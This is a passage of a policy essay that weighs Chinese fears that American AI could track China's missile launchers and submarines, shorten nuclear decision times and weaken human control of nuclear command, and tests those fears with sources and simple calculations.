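| Joint All-Domain Command and Control | Would connect the sensors and fighting units of all the services and of allies | A concept under development |
| Global Information Dominance Experiments | Combine and analyse data, including forecasts about submarines and missiles that may carry nuclear warheads | Tested |
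| AI control of a U-2's radar | Directs the radar during a reconnaissance flight | Tested in a simulated mission |
| University of Missouri detector | Finds suspected Chinese air-defence missile sites in satellite images | Tested in academic research |
| Sensors dropped by RQ-170 stealth drones | Feed a system that maps mobile missile sites and patrol patterns | Reported in an academic article |
| Secret programme to find hidden nuclear missiles | Uses AI to anticipate missile launches | Reported by Reuters in 2018 |

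Maven is the only fielded project in the table, and the Pentagon created it to analyse video in general. Nothing Ding and Jiang cite shows it tracking a Chinese nuclear launcher. The Missouri program is more relevant because it searches Chinese territory for air-defence sites, but these are usually fixed installations with recognisable layouts, which makes them much easier to find than a lone mobile vehicle.

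The two reported projects come closest to the Chinese fear, but the public evidence for them is the weakest. Ding and Jiang describe the dropped sensors in the present tense, as something the United States uses to threaten its adversaries' second strikes. Their source is an academic article from 2015, two years before Maven began, so whatever it describes depends little on recent AI. They present the secret programmes as protection against a nuclear missile attack on the United States. But software that can detect when a missile is about to launch also reveals its location, so a defensive purpose would not reassure a Chinese planner.

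### American tracking before AI

American forces were hunting mobile missiles long before modern AI. *Stalking the Secure Second Strike*, a 2015 article by Austin Long and Brendan Rittenhouse Green, challenged the common view that intelligence on mobile missiles and submarines is very hard to get. Long and Green argued that the United States developed substantial means of tracking both kinds of weapon during and after the Cold War, and that retaliatory forces have been "far more vulnerable than most analysts are willing to credit". A reviewer for ISSF, a forum for scholars of international security, called the article a worthy prizewinner and took it to mean that a lack of intelligence is not an obstacle to a disarming first strike.

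If Long and Green are right, the Chinese experts who doubted in 2014 that American intelligence could locate enough of China's missiles may have underestimated a capability that AI would improve further. But a disarming strike would require finding nearly all of China's launchers within the same few minutes, which is harder than finding some Soviet launchers in peacetime.

Stanley (2006), a US Air Force study of attacks on mobile ballistic missiles, recommended persistent surveillance and a way to tell targets apart before a strike. It also called for a specialised community, drawn from several services and the intelligence agencies, that would hunt launchers and exercise regularly. These recommendations suggest that the United States did not yet have an established organisation for the task.

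Later authors think technology is filling the gaps. Bracken argues in another article that big data analytics and computer vision, joined to drones and precision strikes, are making the hunt "faster, cheaper, and better". Gottemoeller (2021) goes further in *The Standstill Conundrum*, arguing that sensors everywhere, paired with big data analysis, make it possible to detect retaliatory forces reliably. She thinks mobile missiles and submarines may become vulnerable too. She points out that Britain and France could keep small arsenals because they expected them to survive, and China has relied on much the same reasoning. Fetter and Sankaran (2024) write more cautiously in *Emerging technologies and challenges to nuclear stability* that a combination of new technologies "could" allow persistent tracking of mobile launchers, submarines and bombers, which would weaken deterrence and encourage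 an arms race.

Nobody outside the governments concerned can settle the matter. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, says it is too early to judge empirically how AI affects strategic stability, because militaries have only begun to add it to their nuclear systems. He also describes "hype periods", in which people think a technology works better than it does. In such a period, a Chinese planner would overestimate the danger to the launchers, while an American planner might overestimate the chance of destroying them, a mistake that would be far more dangerous in a crisis.

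### Silos

AI adds little to the search for silos, because satellites can already see them and an attacker needs only their coordinates. Whether a silo survives depends on how much blast it can withstand and on the warhead's yield, accuracy and timing. Ding and Jiang say AI is improving nuclear weapons, and one of their examples is new components that can time the detonation of American warheads more precisely. But a better fuze would threaten silos whether or not it used AI.

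AI could be more useful for working out which silos contain missiles, a question that commercial images have not settled. At two warheads per silo, an attacker would need 640 warheads to strike all 320 silos in the northern deserts, but only 200 to strike 100 silos it knew were loaded. A program that monitored every silo for months, looking for cranes and transport vehicles, might help identify the loaded ones. But China could move missiles between silos or load some at night and under cover, and an attacker that guessed wrong would leave live missiles untouched.

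Hundreds of warheads heading for the silos would also be hard to mistake for anything but a nuclear attack, and China might launch some of its missiles before the warheads arrived.

### Conventional strikes and drone swarms

Chinese authors also worry about conventional attacks on nuclear forces, which would not break the taboo on nuclear use. Ding and Jiang list American aircraft that AI is making more capable, such as the F-35 fighter and the new B-21 bomber. They write that the B-21 will have piloted and unpiloted versions, and that a nuclear strike by an unmanned bomber cannot be ruled out. They also include the MQ-25A, an unmanned tanker that has refuelled a fighter in flight, because it lets strike aircraft stay in the air longer.

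A *PLA Daily* article of 20 July 2021, which the Jamestown Foundation cites, describes drone swarms that could get through layered air defences and strike first. The swarms would threaten China's ability to retaliate by attacking its missile launchers, command systems and early-warning systems, giving the attacker "unilaterally assured destruction". Su and Yuan quote almost the same phrase in their bibliography, so the idea may come from a single article.

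A swarm of cheap drones can overwhelm a defence that would stop a few expensive missiles, and each drone can search for a target as it flies, which helps against mobile launchers. But small drones cannot fly far, so a bomber, ship or missile would have to carry them towards launchers that may be more than a thousand kilometres inland. A drone released near the coast may not have enough fuel to search a mountain range. Their small warheads could wreck an exposed launcher but not a hardened silo.

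The northern silo fields are out of range of American conventional cruise missiles, so the conventional threat is greatest to launchers near the coast and to garrisons, radars and command posts, which are fixed and less protected than silos. Damage to these targets could still be serious, especially if it stopped warheads from reaching their launchers.

### Jia and Wang's case against the fear

Jia Zifang, of the China Foreign Affairs University, and Wang Dong, of Peking University, published the most detailed Chinese rebuttal. They think AI will have very little effect on nuclear deterrence. They describe current AI as a tool that processes data according to clear rules, and they criticise colleagues for mixing reasonable inference with science fiction. They do expect AI to make conventional forces considerably stronger. China and the United States would then be better able to cripple each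 other's conventional forces, which Jia and Wang think would make war between the two countries less likely.

They argue that AI faces a shortage of data and deliberate deception when it tracks nuclear forces. It can only process signals that a sensor has picked up, so it cannot recognise a launcher inside a mountain that no sensor can see into. They also argue that drones with conventional warheads cannot destroy hardened silos. Drones with nuclear warheads might, but their limited range would make them less effective than ordinary ballistic missiles. Drones would also have great difficulty finding and destroying every launcher hidden in tunnels deep inside a large country. They make a similar argument about submarines, and conclude that a major power's nuclear forces would survive much as before, whatever their size, and that neither side would have a reason to strike first.

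The Jamestown Foundation attributes the same doubts about drones to "some experts", citing a 2020 article in *The Journal of International Studies*. That is the English name of the Peking University journal that published Jia and Wang. Jamestown's points about silos, range, mountain tunnels and submarines also match theirs. Its account of the sceptical view therefore almost certainly rests on Jia and Wang alone, and should not count as a second source.

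The disagreement is partly about theory. Ding and Jiang argue that AI strengthens attack relative to defence, and that countries are more likely to start wars when attack has the advantage. Jia and Wang call this approach outdated and irrelevant to the strategic balance between major powers, which they say depends on whether each side can still retaliate.

Jia and Wang are persuasive about drones and silos, but their case is weaker for mobile launchers. Their example of a target that sensors cannot detect is a Chinese hypersonic weapon in flight, whereas a launcher on a road is a large vehicle that satellites can photograph. They also say that AI is good at recognising images, which is what a search for launchers would require. They consider attacks by drones, but not an attack in which AI finds a launcher and a ballistic missile destroys it. The tunnels are their strongest argument, although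 a launcher cannot fire from inside one and an attacker could wait for it to come out. Jia and Wang ask whether drones could find all the launchers, but an attacker with missile defences might accept missing a few.

They cited an estimate of about 290 Chinese warheads and took the arsenal's small size as a sign that China was confident its weapons would survive. The stockpile has since more than doubled, and China has built the silo fields. By their reasoning, this growth could mean that China has lost some of that confidence, although its leaders may have had other reasons to expand the arsenal.

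### Models of survivability

The best-known Chinese model of how much of China's force would survive an attack is in Wu's *Living with Uncertainty* (2020). It uses a simplified nuclear exchange to estimate whether China could have retaliated against the Soviet Union in 1984 and the United States in 2000 and 2010. Wu found its ability to retaliate "far from assured" and concluded that China sets a very low standard for effective deterrence. Wu (2019) attributes this low standard to China's faith in the taboo against nuclear use and its preference for political control over survivability. China therefore chose some of this vulnerability, since keeping warheads away from missiles makes an unauthorised launch less likely but leaves more for an enemy to destroy on the ground.

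A simpler calculation than Wu's shows how much finding the launchers matters. Suppose China has 100 launchers with one missile each, and an attacker destroys 90 per cent of the launchers it finds. If it finds half of them, 55 survive. If it finds 90 per cent, 19 survive, and if it finds them all, ten survive. Better tracking helps the attacker a lot at first, but beyond a certain point the attacker gains more from better weapons or from interceptors that can shoot down the last few missiles.

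Some American scholars thought the United States could already heavily damage China's nuclear force. Glaser and Fetter (2016) asked whether it should "preserve and enhance" its damage-limitation capability against China, which implies it already had one. They also quoted a Chinese complaint that something must be seriously wrong if Washington cannot say whether it accepts mutual vulnerability.

A force this vulnerable could still deter if, as Wu believes, an attacker's uncertainty is enough. In *Certainty of Uncertainty*, however, he adds that the uncertainty has to be high enough, and AI could reduce it. An enemy that tracked launchers well enough to expect only one or two to survive an attack might still hesitate, but China could not be sure of that, and no model can predict how much doubt would deter a particular president.

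Wu also thought it highly unlikely, given China's wealth and technical ability, that the United States could push China's deterrent back below its 2010 level. This is only modestly reassuring, because he calculated that the 2010 level was already poor by Western standards. His model also covers only the years before China built its new silos and before recent advances in AI. Wu (2013) observes in *Issues in Sino-US Nuclear Relations* that Chinese scholars have generally welcomed anything that makes their country's weapons harder to destroy, while most Western writers worry more about escalation in a crisis. Improved American tracking of launchers would probably not defeat China's deterrent if Chinese leaders still accept the low standard Wu describes, but even a modest improvement could look like a serious threat if they now want retaliation to be assured.

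## Finding submarines at sea

Ballistic missile submarines are usually the safest part of a nuclear force. Seawater blocks radar and light, and a boat can spend weeks moving slowly through a patrol area as large as a country. *Seeing Through "Transparent Oceans"*, an article in *International Security*, describes a widespread belief that these submarines are secure second-strike forces. China's six boats have never been as safe as this belief suggests, for reasons that predate AI.

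### Few boats, loud machinery and narrow exits

A fleet's size matters less than the number of boats at sea. Britain and France have only four missile submarines each, but both aim to keep one on patrol at all times. The Pentagon calls China's patrols "near-continuous", which Kristensen and colleagues take to mean that at least one boat goes out intermittently. Satellite images from 8 March 2026 show all six of China's missile submarines in port, with four docked at the Longpo base on Hainan Island and two at a shipyard in the north. An attack on both places that day could have hit the whole fleet without having to find any boats at sea. A mountain tunnel at Longpo offers some shelter, and China may be digging a second entrance.

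As with missiles, the attacker's task is easier when few submarines are at sea. If a search had an independent 50 per cent chance of finding each boat, it would find a lone boat half the time, but if five were at sea it would find them all only about 3 per cent of the time.

China's boats are also loud. Kristensen and colleagues cite an estimate that the first Type 094s were about 100 times louder than the quietest American and Russian missile submarines, though the figure comes from a 2016 post on a submarine blog and is only a rough guide. In deep water, the intensity of sound falls with the square of the distance. On that estimate, a microphone that could detect a quiet American boat at two kilometres could detect an early Type 094 at about 20, over an area 100 times as large. China's two newest boats are probably quieter.

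The seas around China make it harder for its submarines to hide. The Bohai Sea, in the north, averages about 18 metres deep, and the hull of a Type 094 is roughly 12 metres across. The South China Sea is much better for hiding, with a basin more than 4,000 metres deep. But to reach the open Pacific from either sea, a submarine has to pass through the island chain that runs from Japan through Taiwan to the Philippines. The main gaps, the Miyako Strait and the Luzon Strait, are each about 250 kilometres wide, and American allies or partners hold the islands on both sides.

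The United States and its allies began watching these boats without waiting for better AI. Kristensen and colleagues cite a 2019 news report in which Western military officials said privately that the United States, Japan, Australia and Britain were already trying to track China's missile submarines as if they were armed and on patrol.

### What AI could add to the search

Navies find submarines mainly with passive sonar, underwater microphones that listen without making a sound. A submarine's pumps and turbines give off steady tones and its propeller adds a regular beat, but ships, waves, rain and animals drown out most of this. Computers split the recording into frequencies, and an operator looks for a faint tone that lasts for minutes. A neural network trained on labelled recordings can do this for hundreds of microphones at once, and may pick out patterns too weak or scattered for a person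 to notice.

Detection range grows more slowly than the sensitivity of the software. If a program can recognise a boat from a sound half as strong as an operator needs, the range grows by a factor of √2, from 20 kilometres to 28. If engineers then make the boat ten times quieter, the range falls to about nine kilometres, less than half of what it was before AI. China can therefore offset a modest improvement in American software by building quieter boats, although building a submarine takes years, much longer than updating software. The software also needs recordings to learn from, and none exist for a boat that has not yet gone to sea.

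AI software could also combine sound with other evidence. Satellites can photograph an empty berth, and intercepted radio traffic can show that escorts are preparing to sail. A patrol aircraft with a magnetic sensor can confirm a steel hull, but only at short range. If a satellite passes over Hainan every 12 hours and a submarine travels at 15 kilometres per hour, the boat could be 180 kilometres away before an analyst notices it has gone. The software could search that area for faint signals that several microphones have picked up and that together fit the path of one submarine.

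The United States and its allies want AI-assisted systems for finding submarines. AUKUS, the pact through which Australia will acquire nuclear-powered submarines with American and British help, also covers anti-submarine sensor networks that use AI for analysis, according to *Rewriting the Rules of Submarine Stealth* (2024). The article includes a warning that this technology "cuts both ways" because everyone's submarines are becoming easier to detect. An agreement to develop these networks does not show that they can track a Chinese submarine for a whole patrol.

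### A claimed detection rate of 95 per cent

In September 2025, the German broadcaster DW described a Chinese study of an AI-driven anti-submarine system with a reported detection rate of 95 per cent. Its article, *Could Chinese AI threaten Western submarines?*, suggested that the claim might be psychological warfare. The trade publication Army Recognition, in *China claims artificial intelligence breakthrough threatening the stealth of US nuclear submarines*, considered the system's performance outside controlled experiments uncertain.

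The figure means little without the detection distance and the number of false alarms. False alarms are as much of a problem at sea as in the search for launchers. If a system tested the signal from each of 50 underwater microphones once a minute, a false alarm rate of 0.1 per cent would produce 72 false reports a day for ships and aircraft to check.

The claim is still relevant to Chinese fears. Western submarines are generally quieter than China's, so if the system worked as claimed, an American equivalent would find Chinese submarines even more easily. A planner in Beijing who believed the 95 per cent figure would have good reason to worry about unpublished American research.

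### Underwater vehicles in the straits

Chinese analysts also write about uncrewed underwater vehicles, which can carry sensors and, if large enough, weapons. *Experts See Risk and Reward to Integrating AI in Nuclear Weapons*, published in the Jamestown Foundation's China Brief, summarizes their argument. The vehicles are fairly cheap, so a navy could post many of them at straits that missile submarines must use. After a vehicle detected a submarine, AI and remote sensing would help it follow the submarine continuously and keep it out of certain areas. The analysts are describing Chinese vehicles that threaten other countries' submarines, but American vehicles could use the same method, and the island chain would suit them well.

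The worry about China's own missile submarines comes from a December 2024 article in the Chinese journal *Theory and Practice of International Relations*. According to China Brief, an expert at the University of International Relations in Beijing wrote that researchers are studying how AI affects the survivability of missile submarines because China has fewer of them than other nuclear powers and its submarines all perform worse. China does have fewer than Russia and the United States, which has 14, but not fewer than Britain or France, so the argument about performance is stronger.

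Jia and Wang had rejected the idea four years earlier, arguing that a limited number of vehicles could hardly find and sink every missile submarine in the ocean. As a test of this argument, the table lists the smallest number of vehicles that could cover each area if they stayed still and detected any submarine within the stated range.

| Area to cover | Range of 1 km | Range of 5 km | Range of 20 km |
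|---|---|---|---|
| A strait 250 km wide | 125 | 25 | 7 |
| The Bohai Sea, about 77,000 km² | 24,500 | 980 | 60 |
| An ocean patrol area of 1 million km² | 318,000 | 12,700 | 800 |

These are minimums, because the areas the vehicles cover have to overlap and vehicles have to leave to recharge. If each spent a third of its time on station, watching a strait at a detection range of five kilometres would take 75 vehicles, which a large navy could afford. Covering the ocean patrol area would take about 38,000. Jia and Wang are right about the open ocean, but a submarine that has to pass through a strait to get there is much more exposed. Small vehicles probably can't detect submarines at the longest range, because they have room only for small microphones.

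Following a submarine is harder than detecting it. Water resistance grows with the square of speed, so a battery-powered underwater vehicle that doubles its speed travels only about a quarter as far. A nuclear-powered submarine can outrun most such vehicles. Radio waves barely penetrate seawater, so a vehicle has to surface or send out sound to report a contact, and either could give it away. Jia and Wang quote a more general objection from Amos Yadlin, an Israeli security expert, that the laws of physics prevent swarms from being cheap, light, fast, intelligent, long-range and powerful all at once. Jia and Wang accept, however, that underwater vehicles could serve as cheap forward sensors on a conventional battlefield.

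The vehicles could be dangerous even if they never found a missile submarine. In a 2019 paper that Jia and Wang quote in a footnote, Tong Zhao and Li Bin pointed out that the vehicles threaten China's missile submarines and attack submarines equally. If the United States sent them after attack submarines alone, China might still think its sea-based deterrent was in danger and respond with force. The United States could see that response as a provocation and escalate.

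### Firing from defended waters

A submarine that can hit its targets from home waters does not need to pass through a strait. The older JL-2 missile has a range of 7,200 kilometres and can reach Alaska and Hawaii from waters near China, but the submarine would have to sail deep into the Pacific to threaten the rest of the United States. The JL-3 can fly roughly 10,000 kilometres. That would put Seattle in range from the Bohai Sea, about 8,600 kilometres away by the shortest route, but not from Hainan, 11,100 kilometres away. Washington, D.C. would be out of range even from the Bohai Sea, at 11,200 kilometres.

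Kristensen and colleagues think that in a war China would probably keep its submarines in a "bastion", a protected area in the South China Sea or the Bohai Sea. Surface warships, aircraft and perhaps attack submarines already seem to accompany them in the South China Sea. These escorts could drive off the aircraft and ships that an adversary would need to follow up a faint contact. But they also show roughly where the submarines are, and a bastion is a much smaller area to search than the Pacific. However, American vehicles would have to enter the Bohai Sea through a strait about 100 kilometres wide that China controls, and echoes and heavy shipping there would shorten their detection range.

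China's current submarines can therefore have either deep water in the south or longer reach in the north, but not both. Since May 2025, one Type 094 has periodically docked at Jianggezhuang, an old northern base where none had appeared for almost a decade. Kristensen and colleagues cannot tell whether China intends to operate more often from the north.

### The July 2026 test

On 6 July 2026, a Chinese nuclear-powered submarine fired a missile with a dummy warhead into the Pacific. China's state news agency announced the launch within an hour and said the missile had landed in the planned area, according to Global Times' *PLA Navy conducts test launch of strategic missile by submarine* (2026). South China Morning Post's *Nuclear-powered Chinese submarine fires test missile in the Pacific* (2026) describes it as the first known Chinese test from a submarine since 1982 and the first from a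 nuclear-powered one, but Kristensen and colleagues list a reported JL-3 test in 2018 and at least two since. The public announcement and the distance the missile flew were probably what was new.

Experts disagree about which missile it was. Kristensen and colleagues believe it was a JL-2 that flew more than 7,200 kilometres, reaching its full range for the first time. Jeffrey Lewis, who studies China's nuclear forces at Middlebury College in Vermont, told reporters it was probably a JL-3, according to the Cypriot news site Philenews (2026). Zhang Junshe, a Chinese military commentator, told Global Times it was probably the missile China paraded in September 2025, with a range of more than 8,000 kilometres. A JL-2 would be an odd choice if, as the Pentagon estimates, China has already replaced the JL-2s on its submarines. Whichever missile it was, the test did not demonstrate the range needed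 to hit Seattle from the Bohai Sea unless the missile flew well beyond 7,200 kilometres.

The launch shows that a Chinese submarine, its crew and a long-range missile can work together. That is useful evidence, since Lewis says China has historically tested its intercontinental missiles less than other countries. He expects more such tests. One peacetime launch cannot prove, as Zhang said it did, that China could retaliate reliably from anywhere in the western Pacific. Zhang also described submarines patrolling the deep ocean, where they are extremely hard to find, but China's submarines would probably stay in defended waters during a war.

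udn presents the test, along with the new silos, as an effort to help China's nuclear forces survive. Longer-range missiles do help a submarine survive by letting it stay at home. The test itself is evidence about whether a boat could fire its missiles, and nobody was trying to sink the submarine before it fired.

### The next submarines

A quieter submarine with a longer-range missile would ease China's choice between operating in deep water and staying within missile range of the United States. In 2024 the Pentagon expected China to start building the new Type 096 soon, and some experts think it could be as quiet as Russia's newest missile submarines. According to Hudson Valley Post (2026), Rear Admiral Mike Brookes, director of US naval intelligence, testified in March 2026 that China's next missile submarine was expected to carry a new missile, the JL-4, that can reach the American mainland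 from heavily defended waters. The missile would need a range of about 13,600 kilometres to hit Washington from the South China Sea. If the Type 096 serves alongside the Type 094, China could have eight to ten missile submarines and keep more of them at sea.

The United States also expects China to be able to send nuclear-armed submarines to the North Pole within a few years, according to Semafor's *Concerns rise over China's growing naval might* (2026). Washington is about 5,700 kilometres from the pole, within range even of the JL-2, and the ice would keep surface ships away and hamper patrol aircraft. But the direct route from China runs through the Bering Strait, which is shallow, only about 85 kilometres wide, and has Alaska on one side.

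## Decision time, command systems and cyberattack

China can retaliate with missiles that survive an attack only if their crews receive an order to fire. Its deterrent therefore also depends on its nuclear command system, meaning the sensors, communications and procedures through which leaders receive warning and order nuclear use. Some Chinese researchers worry that AI will speed up American nuclear decisions so much that nobody has time to think. Others worry that hackers using AI could blind or deceive China's warning and command networks.

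### The clock in a nuclear alert

An alert usually begins when infrared satellites detect the hot exhaust of a missile. Radars then pick up the warheads, which confirms the attack. Officers assess it and brief the leader, who decides what to do, and the order goes out to the launch crews. A country that wants to fire its missiles before it loses them has to finish all this before the warheads land.

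The table gives the time available in three hypothetical American attacks on China. The flight times are calculated for the path that takes the least energy, ignoring the atmosphere and the rocket's powered phase. The times for the other steps are assumptions, chosen to show how those steps use up the available time.

| Minutes | North Dakota missile base to the Yumen silos, 10,000 km | Submarine in the Philippine Sea to the Yumen silos, 4,000 km | The same submarine to Beijing, 2,500 km |
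|---|---|---|---|
| Flight time | 32 | 18 | 13 |
| Detection and first report | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Confirmation by radar | 10 | 5 | 4 |
| Sending the order and launching | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Left for assessment and decision | 16 | 7 | 3 |

Leaders in Beijing would have 16 minutes to decide in the first case and three in the last. A submarine could shorten the missile's flight further by firing it along a lower, faster path.

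Decision time matters most to a country that may launch on warning. The United States keeps that option, and an early-warning counterstrike posture would give it to China too. If China waited to be hit before retaliating, it would have far longer to decide, though a few minutes' warning would still help launchers leave their garrisons and leaders reach shelter.

Better software could shorten the times in the second and third rows, but not the missile's flight time. If AI confirmed an attack instantly, the leader would have more time to decide. The leader would have less time only if the missiles were launched from closer range, or if the military used the faster analysis to press for a faster decision.

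### The claim of 90 seconds

Stanciuc quotes the two researchers at the Academy of Military Sciences as saying that the United States could cut its nuclear decision process from what they call the traditional 15 to 30 minutes to 90 seconds or less. A fuller version of the quotation in La Nouvelle Tribune attributes the reduction to AI "and other technologies". Clubic treats the 90-second figure as one of the researchers' scenarios.

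The plausibility of the claim depends on which steps the 90 seconds would cover, and the press accounts do not explain this. If they cover the whole alert, from the first satellite signal to the launch order, the president would be acting on satellite data alone, because radar confirmation takes longer than 90 seconds in every column of the table. If they cover only gathering the data and drawing up options, software might well be that fast, and the president would keep most of the remaining time.

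The traditional figure is also close to the flight times in the table, so it may describe how long a leader has before the warheads land more than how long officers need to do their work. AI does not change the time before the warheads land. The human part of the process has no fixed length. An American president needs nobody's approval to order a nuclear launch and could in principle do so in seconds. But a president reading 250 words a minute would get through only about 375 words in 90 seconds, very little for a briefing on whether to start a nuclear war.

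Ding and Jiang give a similar figure, writing that a team at Carnegie Mellon University used satellites, existing networks and AI to cut decision time from about 20 minutes to 20 seconds, with the American military's support. They cite an October 2020 article in the trade magazine *Aviation Week & Space Technology*. They use the figure in a passage on nuclear command but do not say that the work involved nuclear weapons. The time it takes to pass a target to a gun or an aircraft would be a poor guide to how long a president needs to make a decision about nuclear weapons.

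Even if the 90-second figure were accurate, such speed would add little to a planned first strike, because the attacker chooses the moment and can deliberate for weeks beforehand. It would matter more against mobile launchers. If approving an attack on each newly sighted launcher took 30 minutes, and a submarine's missile then took 13 minutes to arrive, a launcher driving at 40 kilometres per hour could be anywhere within an area of about 2,600 square kilometres. A 90-second approval would shrink that area to about 300 square kilometres. But a president who had already ordered the strike would probably let officers update the aim points, so approval would not be the main delay.

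If a warning is false, a faster process is more dangerous because it leaves less time to discover the mistake or hear an explanation from Beijing. But even 30 minutes might not be enough for that explanation. Chinese officials refused to answer American calls after a Chinese balloon crossed the United States in February 2023. In AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026), Carla Freeman of the Johns Hopkins School of Advanced International Studies says that nobody in the Chinese system wants to talk to the Americans until the top leaders have settled on a response, which may take days.

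The Academy's estimate has at least implicit critics in China. Jia and Wang accept that AI speeds up the observe, orient, decide and act cycle in battle, but deny that this affects stability based on nuclear deterrence. The table partly supports them, since the missile's flight time sets the deadline for a nuclear decision. But their argument is about whether each side can still retaliate, and a false alarm could start a nuclear war even if both can.

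### What the American military wants from AI

US Air Force and Space Force officials hope AI will speed up decisions and help deliver orders quickly and securely, according to The War Zone's *How The Military Wants AI To Help Control America’s Nuclear Arsenal*. They also see uses in processing intelligence and managing maintenance and logistics. General John Hyten, then the commander of US Strategic Command, said in 2018 that AI would have an important role in the next generation of nuclear command systems.

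The same officials say that a machine alone will never be in a position to decide on nuclear use, and that humans must always be "in or at least on the loop". A human in the loop must approve an action before it happens, while a human on the loop supervises a machine that acts unless somebody stops it. The second arrangement might be harmless for scheduling repairs, but it would be alarming for anything close to a launch order. In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the Pentagon promised to keep a human in the loop for decisions on nuclear use.

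American practice has been more cautious than Chinese authors tend to suggest. Breaking Defense's *ChatNC3* reported in January 2025 that the US military had kept nuclear command off limits while it experimented with AI almost everywhere else. Two months later, Ding and Jiang wrote that AI was spreading ever deeper into American nuclear command systems. For the general trend they cite a 2019 article by Mark Fitzpatrick, a Western arms control specialist, who thought such systems relied increasingly on machine learning and on older programs that follow rules written by experts.

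Their examples are weaker. One is the Strategic Automated Command and Control System, which carries nuclear and conventional orders to Air Force units. By their own account, the upgrade consists of modern data storage and memory. This would let officers retrieve information faster without any AI. Another is the Global Information Dominance Experiments, exercises in predicting what an adversary would do.

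Pathfinder is the closest example of AI in a working warning system. It uses machine learning to analyse data from the North Warning System, a chain of radars across the far north of North America. It has detected and tracked small drones, and the commands that use it hope it will also improve the detection of bombers and cruise missiles. A bomber takes hours to cross the Pacific, so analysing its track faster would not shorten the decision to anything like 90 seconds.

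Saltini, Mishra and Reiner (2025), in *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications*, treat strategic warning, decision support and adaptive targeting as separate subsystems of nuclear command. AI in any of them could influence a launch decision without being involved in the launch order itself. Philip Reiner, an American and one of the three, told the *New York Times* that nobody is handing launch decisions to AI, but that AI will shape all the information on which leaders base them. This describes the danger more realistically than the idea of a machine that launches weapons by itself.

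China's minister of state security, Chen Yixin, wrote in September 2026 that AI had gone from a supporting role on the battlefield to a key one, and cited AI-directed strikes in the American and Israeli war with Iran, according to AsiaOne. He was describing conventional strikes, so his article is not evidence that China's leaders believe in the 90-second scenario.

### How human control can weaken

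Zhang Gaosheng, a researcher at the foreign ministry's think tank, the China Institute of International Studies, argued in April 2025 that AI in nuclear command systems would raise the risk of escalation. Ding and Jiang make the argument most fully. They do not expect the United States to let a machine launch missiles, but they argue that the person who formally makes the final decision will come to depend on the machine's judgement.

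The first reason they give is time pressure. A commander in a nuclear crisis has to absorb a great deal of information within minutes, under extreme stress and knowing that a mistake could be catastrophic. A program that sorts the data and recommends an action is then very hard to refuse, so the commander may hand over part of the decision without anyone having planned it.

They also think people trust machines too readily. Drawing on a 2015 chapter by the psychologist Patricia Hardré, they say users tend to accept a system's output uncritically and neglect regular checks. Users also assume, often wrongly, that an old system's safeguards have carried over to its replacement. People resent betrayal by another person more than failure by a machine, so they may lose less trust in a machine that fails than in a colleague who does.

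Their wartime example is Lavender, an AI system that Israel used in Gaza to identify suspected targets. Its operators told the Israeli magazine *+972* that they did little except approve its choices. The comparison with nuclear command is imperfect, because Lavender's operators approved targets routinely, which encourages people to stop checking, whereas a warning of nuclear attack is rare and would get everyone's full attention. But officers who have never faced a real nuclear alert have had no chance to learn when the software is wrong.

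An American incident in 2026 is closer to the Chinese fear. That spring, an analyst at US Special Operations Command used a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, to write an intelligence report. The report falsely indicated that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme, and the American military quickly prepared to intercept the ship by force. CNN broke the story in September, and Biddle (2026) retold it for the American news site The Intercept in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War*. The incident did not involve nuclear command, and the title is a guess, because China might not have answered the seizure of one ship with war. Still, the report came close to causing a clash between two nuclear powers, even though people supervised the model at every stage.

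Ding and Jiang add that AI's advice may be poor because AI learns from examples, and there are hardly any of nuclear crises. American critics say the same. Paul Scharre, an expert on military AI, told Breaking Defense that self-driving cars still crash despite abundant road data, and asked, "What is the training data set we have for nuclear war?" Engineers could train a model on simulated wars, but it would then learn the simulation designers' beliefs about the enemy.

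More training data would not remove the ambiguity between nuclear and conventional forces. An image of a DF-26 launcher, for example, may not show which kind of warhead is loaded. Command systems are ambiguous too. An attack on the Strategic Automated Command and Control System, meant only to disrupt American bombing in a conventional war, would also damage a nuclear network. Ding and Jiang doubt that AI could infer the attacker's intention from the damage.

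Finally, Ding and Jiang argue that American developers will build their hostility towards China into the software, making it more likely to recommend an attack. They give no example of an American system with this bias, though it is plausible in principle because models inherit assumptions from their data and makers. The argument would apply equally to Chinese software trained on Chinese views of the United States.

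### Whether AI could buy time

Other Chinese experts expect AI to give commanders more time. In the Jamestown Foundation's survey, they say commanders may be overwhelmed by information about an adversary's actions, and AI could quickly screen the data and separate real warnings from false ones. Ding and Jiang recommend similar uses of AI for China, because better warning and command systems would allow more time for decisions and make mistakes less likely. Their objection is therefore to American AI in particular, or at least to relying on it too much.

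Marion Messmer, of the London think tank Chatham House, makes the same case from outside China. AI in early warning could help prevent nuclear escalation, she argues, if governments understand the risks better than they do now, according to Messmer (2025), in *What happens if AI goes nuclear?*

Past false alarms give some support to both sides. On 9 November 1979, a training program simulating a large Soviet attack appeared on live screens at the headquarters of North American air defence. Officers checked the satellites and radars and found no missiles. Software could have made that comparison in seconds, leaving officers more time to question the warning. In September 1983, a Soviet satellite system mistook sunlight on clouds for five American missile launches. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm, partly because he expected a real American attack to involve far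 more missiles. A program trained only on the satellite's data might not have taken that into account.

The number of errors depends on how carefully people check the software's answers. Suppose officers working alone mistake five out of every 1,000 false alarms for real attacks, and a program mistakes ten. If officers check the program's answers carefully and catch nine of the ten errors, one gets through, a fifth as many as when they work alone. If they are rushed or trusting and catch only one, nine get through, almost twice as many as when they work alone.

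Clubic notes that keeping a human in control also means having time to verify what the AI reports. A country that intends to ride out an attack can give its officers that time, but one that wants to launch before the warheads land has to finish checking in the few minutes left, as shown in the table. A country that treats speed as an advantage in itself may not check at all.

Retired Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, who led the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, argues in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (2025) that only human leaders should decide whether to launch nuclear weapons. He says Xi and Biden endorsed this principle in 2024. The principle would not prevent the problem that Reiner and Ding and Jiang describe, in which people make the decision but base it on information they have not checked. Horowitz thinks the danger may change as people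 gain experience with AI. That is reasonable for programs that officers use every day, but nobody can gain much experience of nuclear alerts.

### Cyberattacks on China's command system

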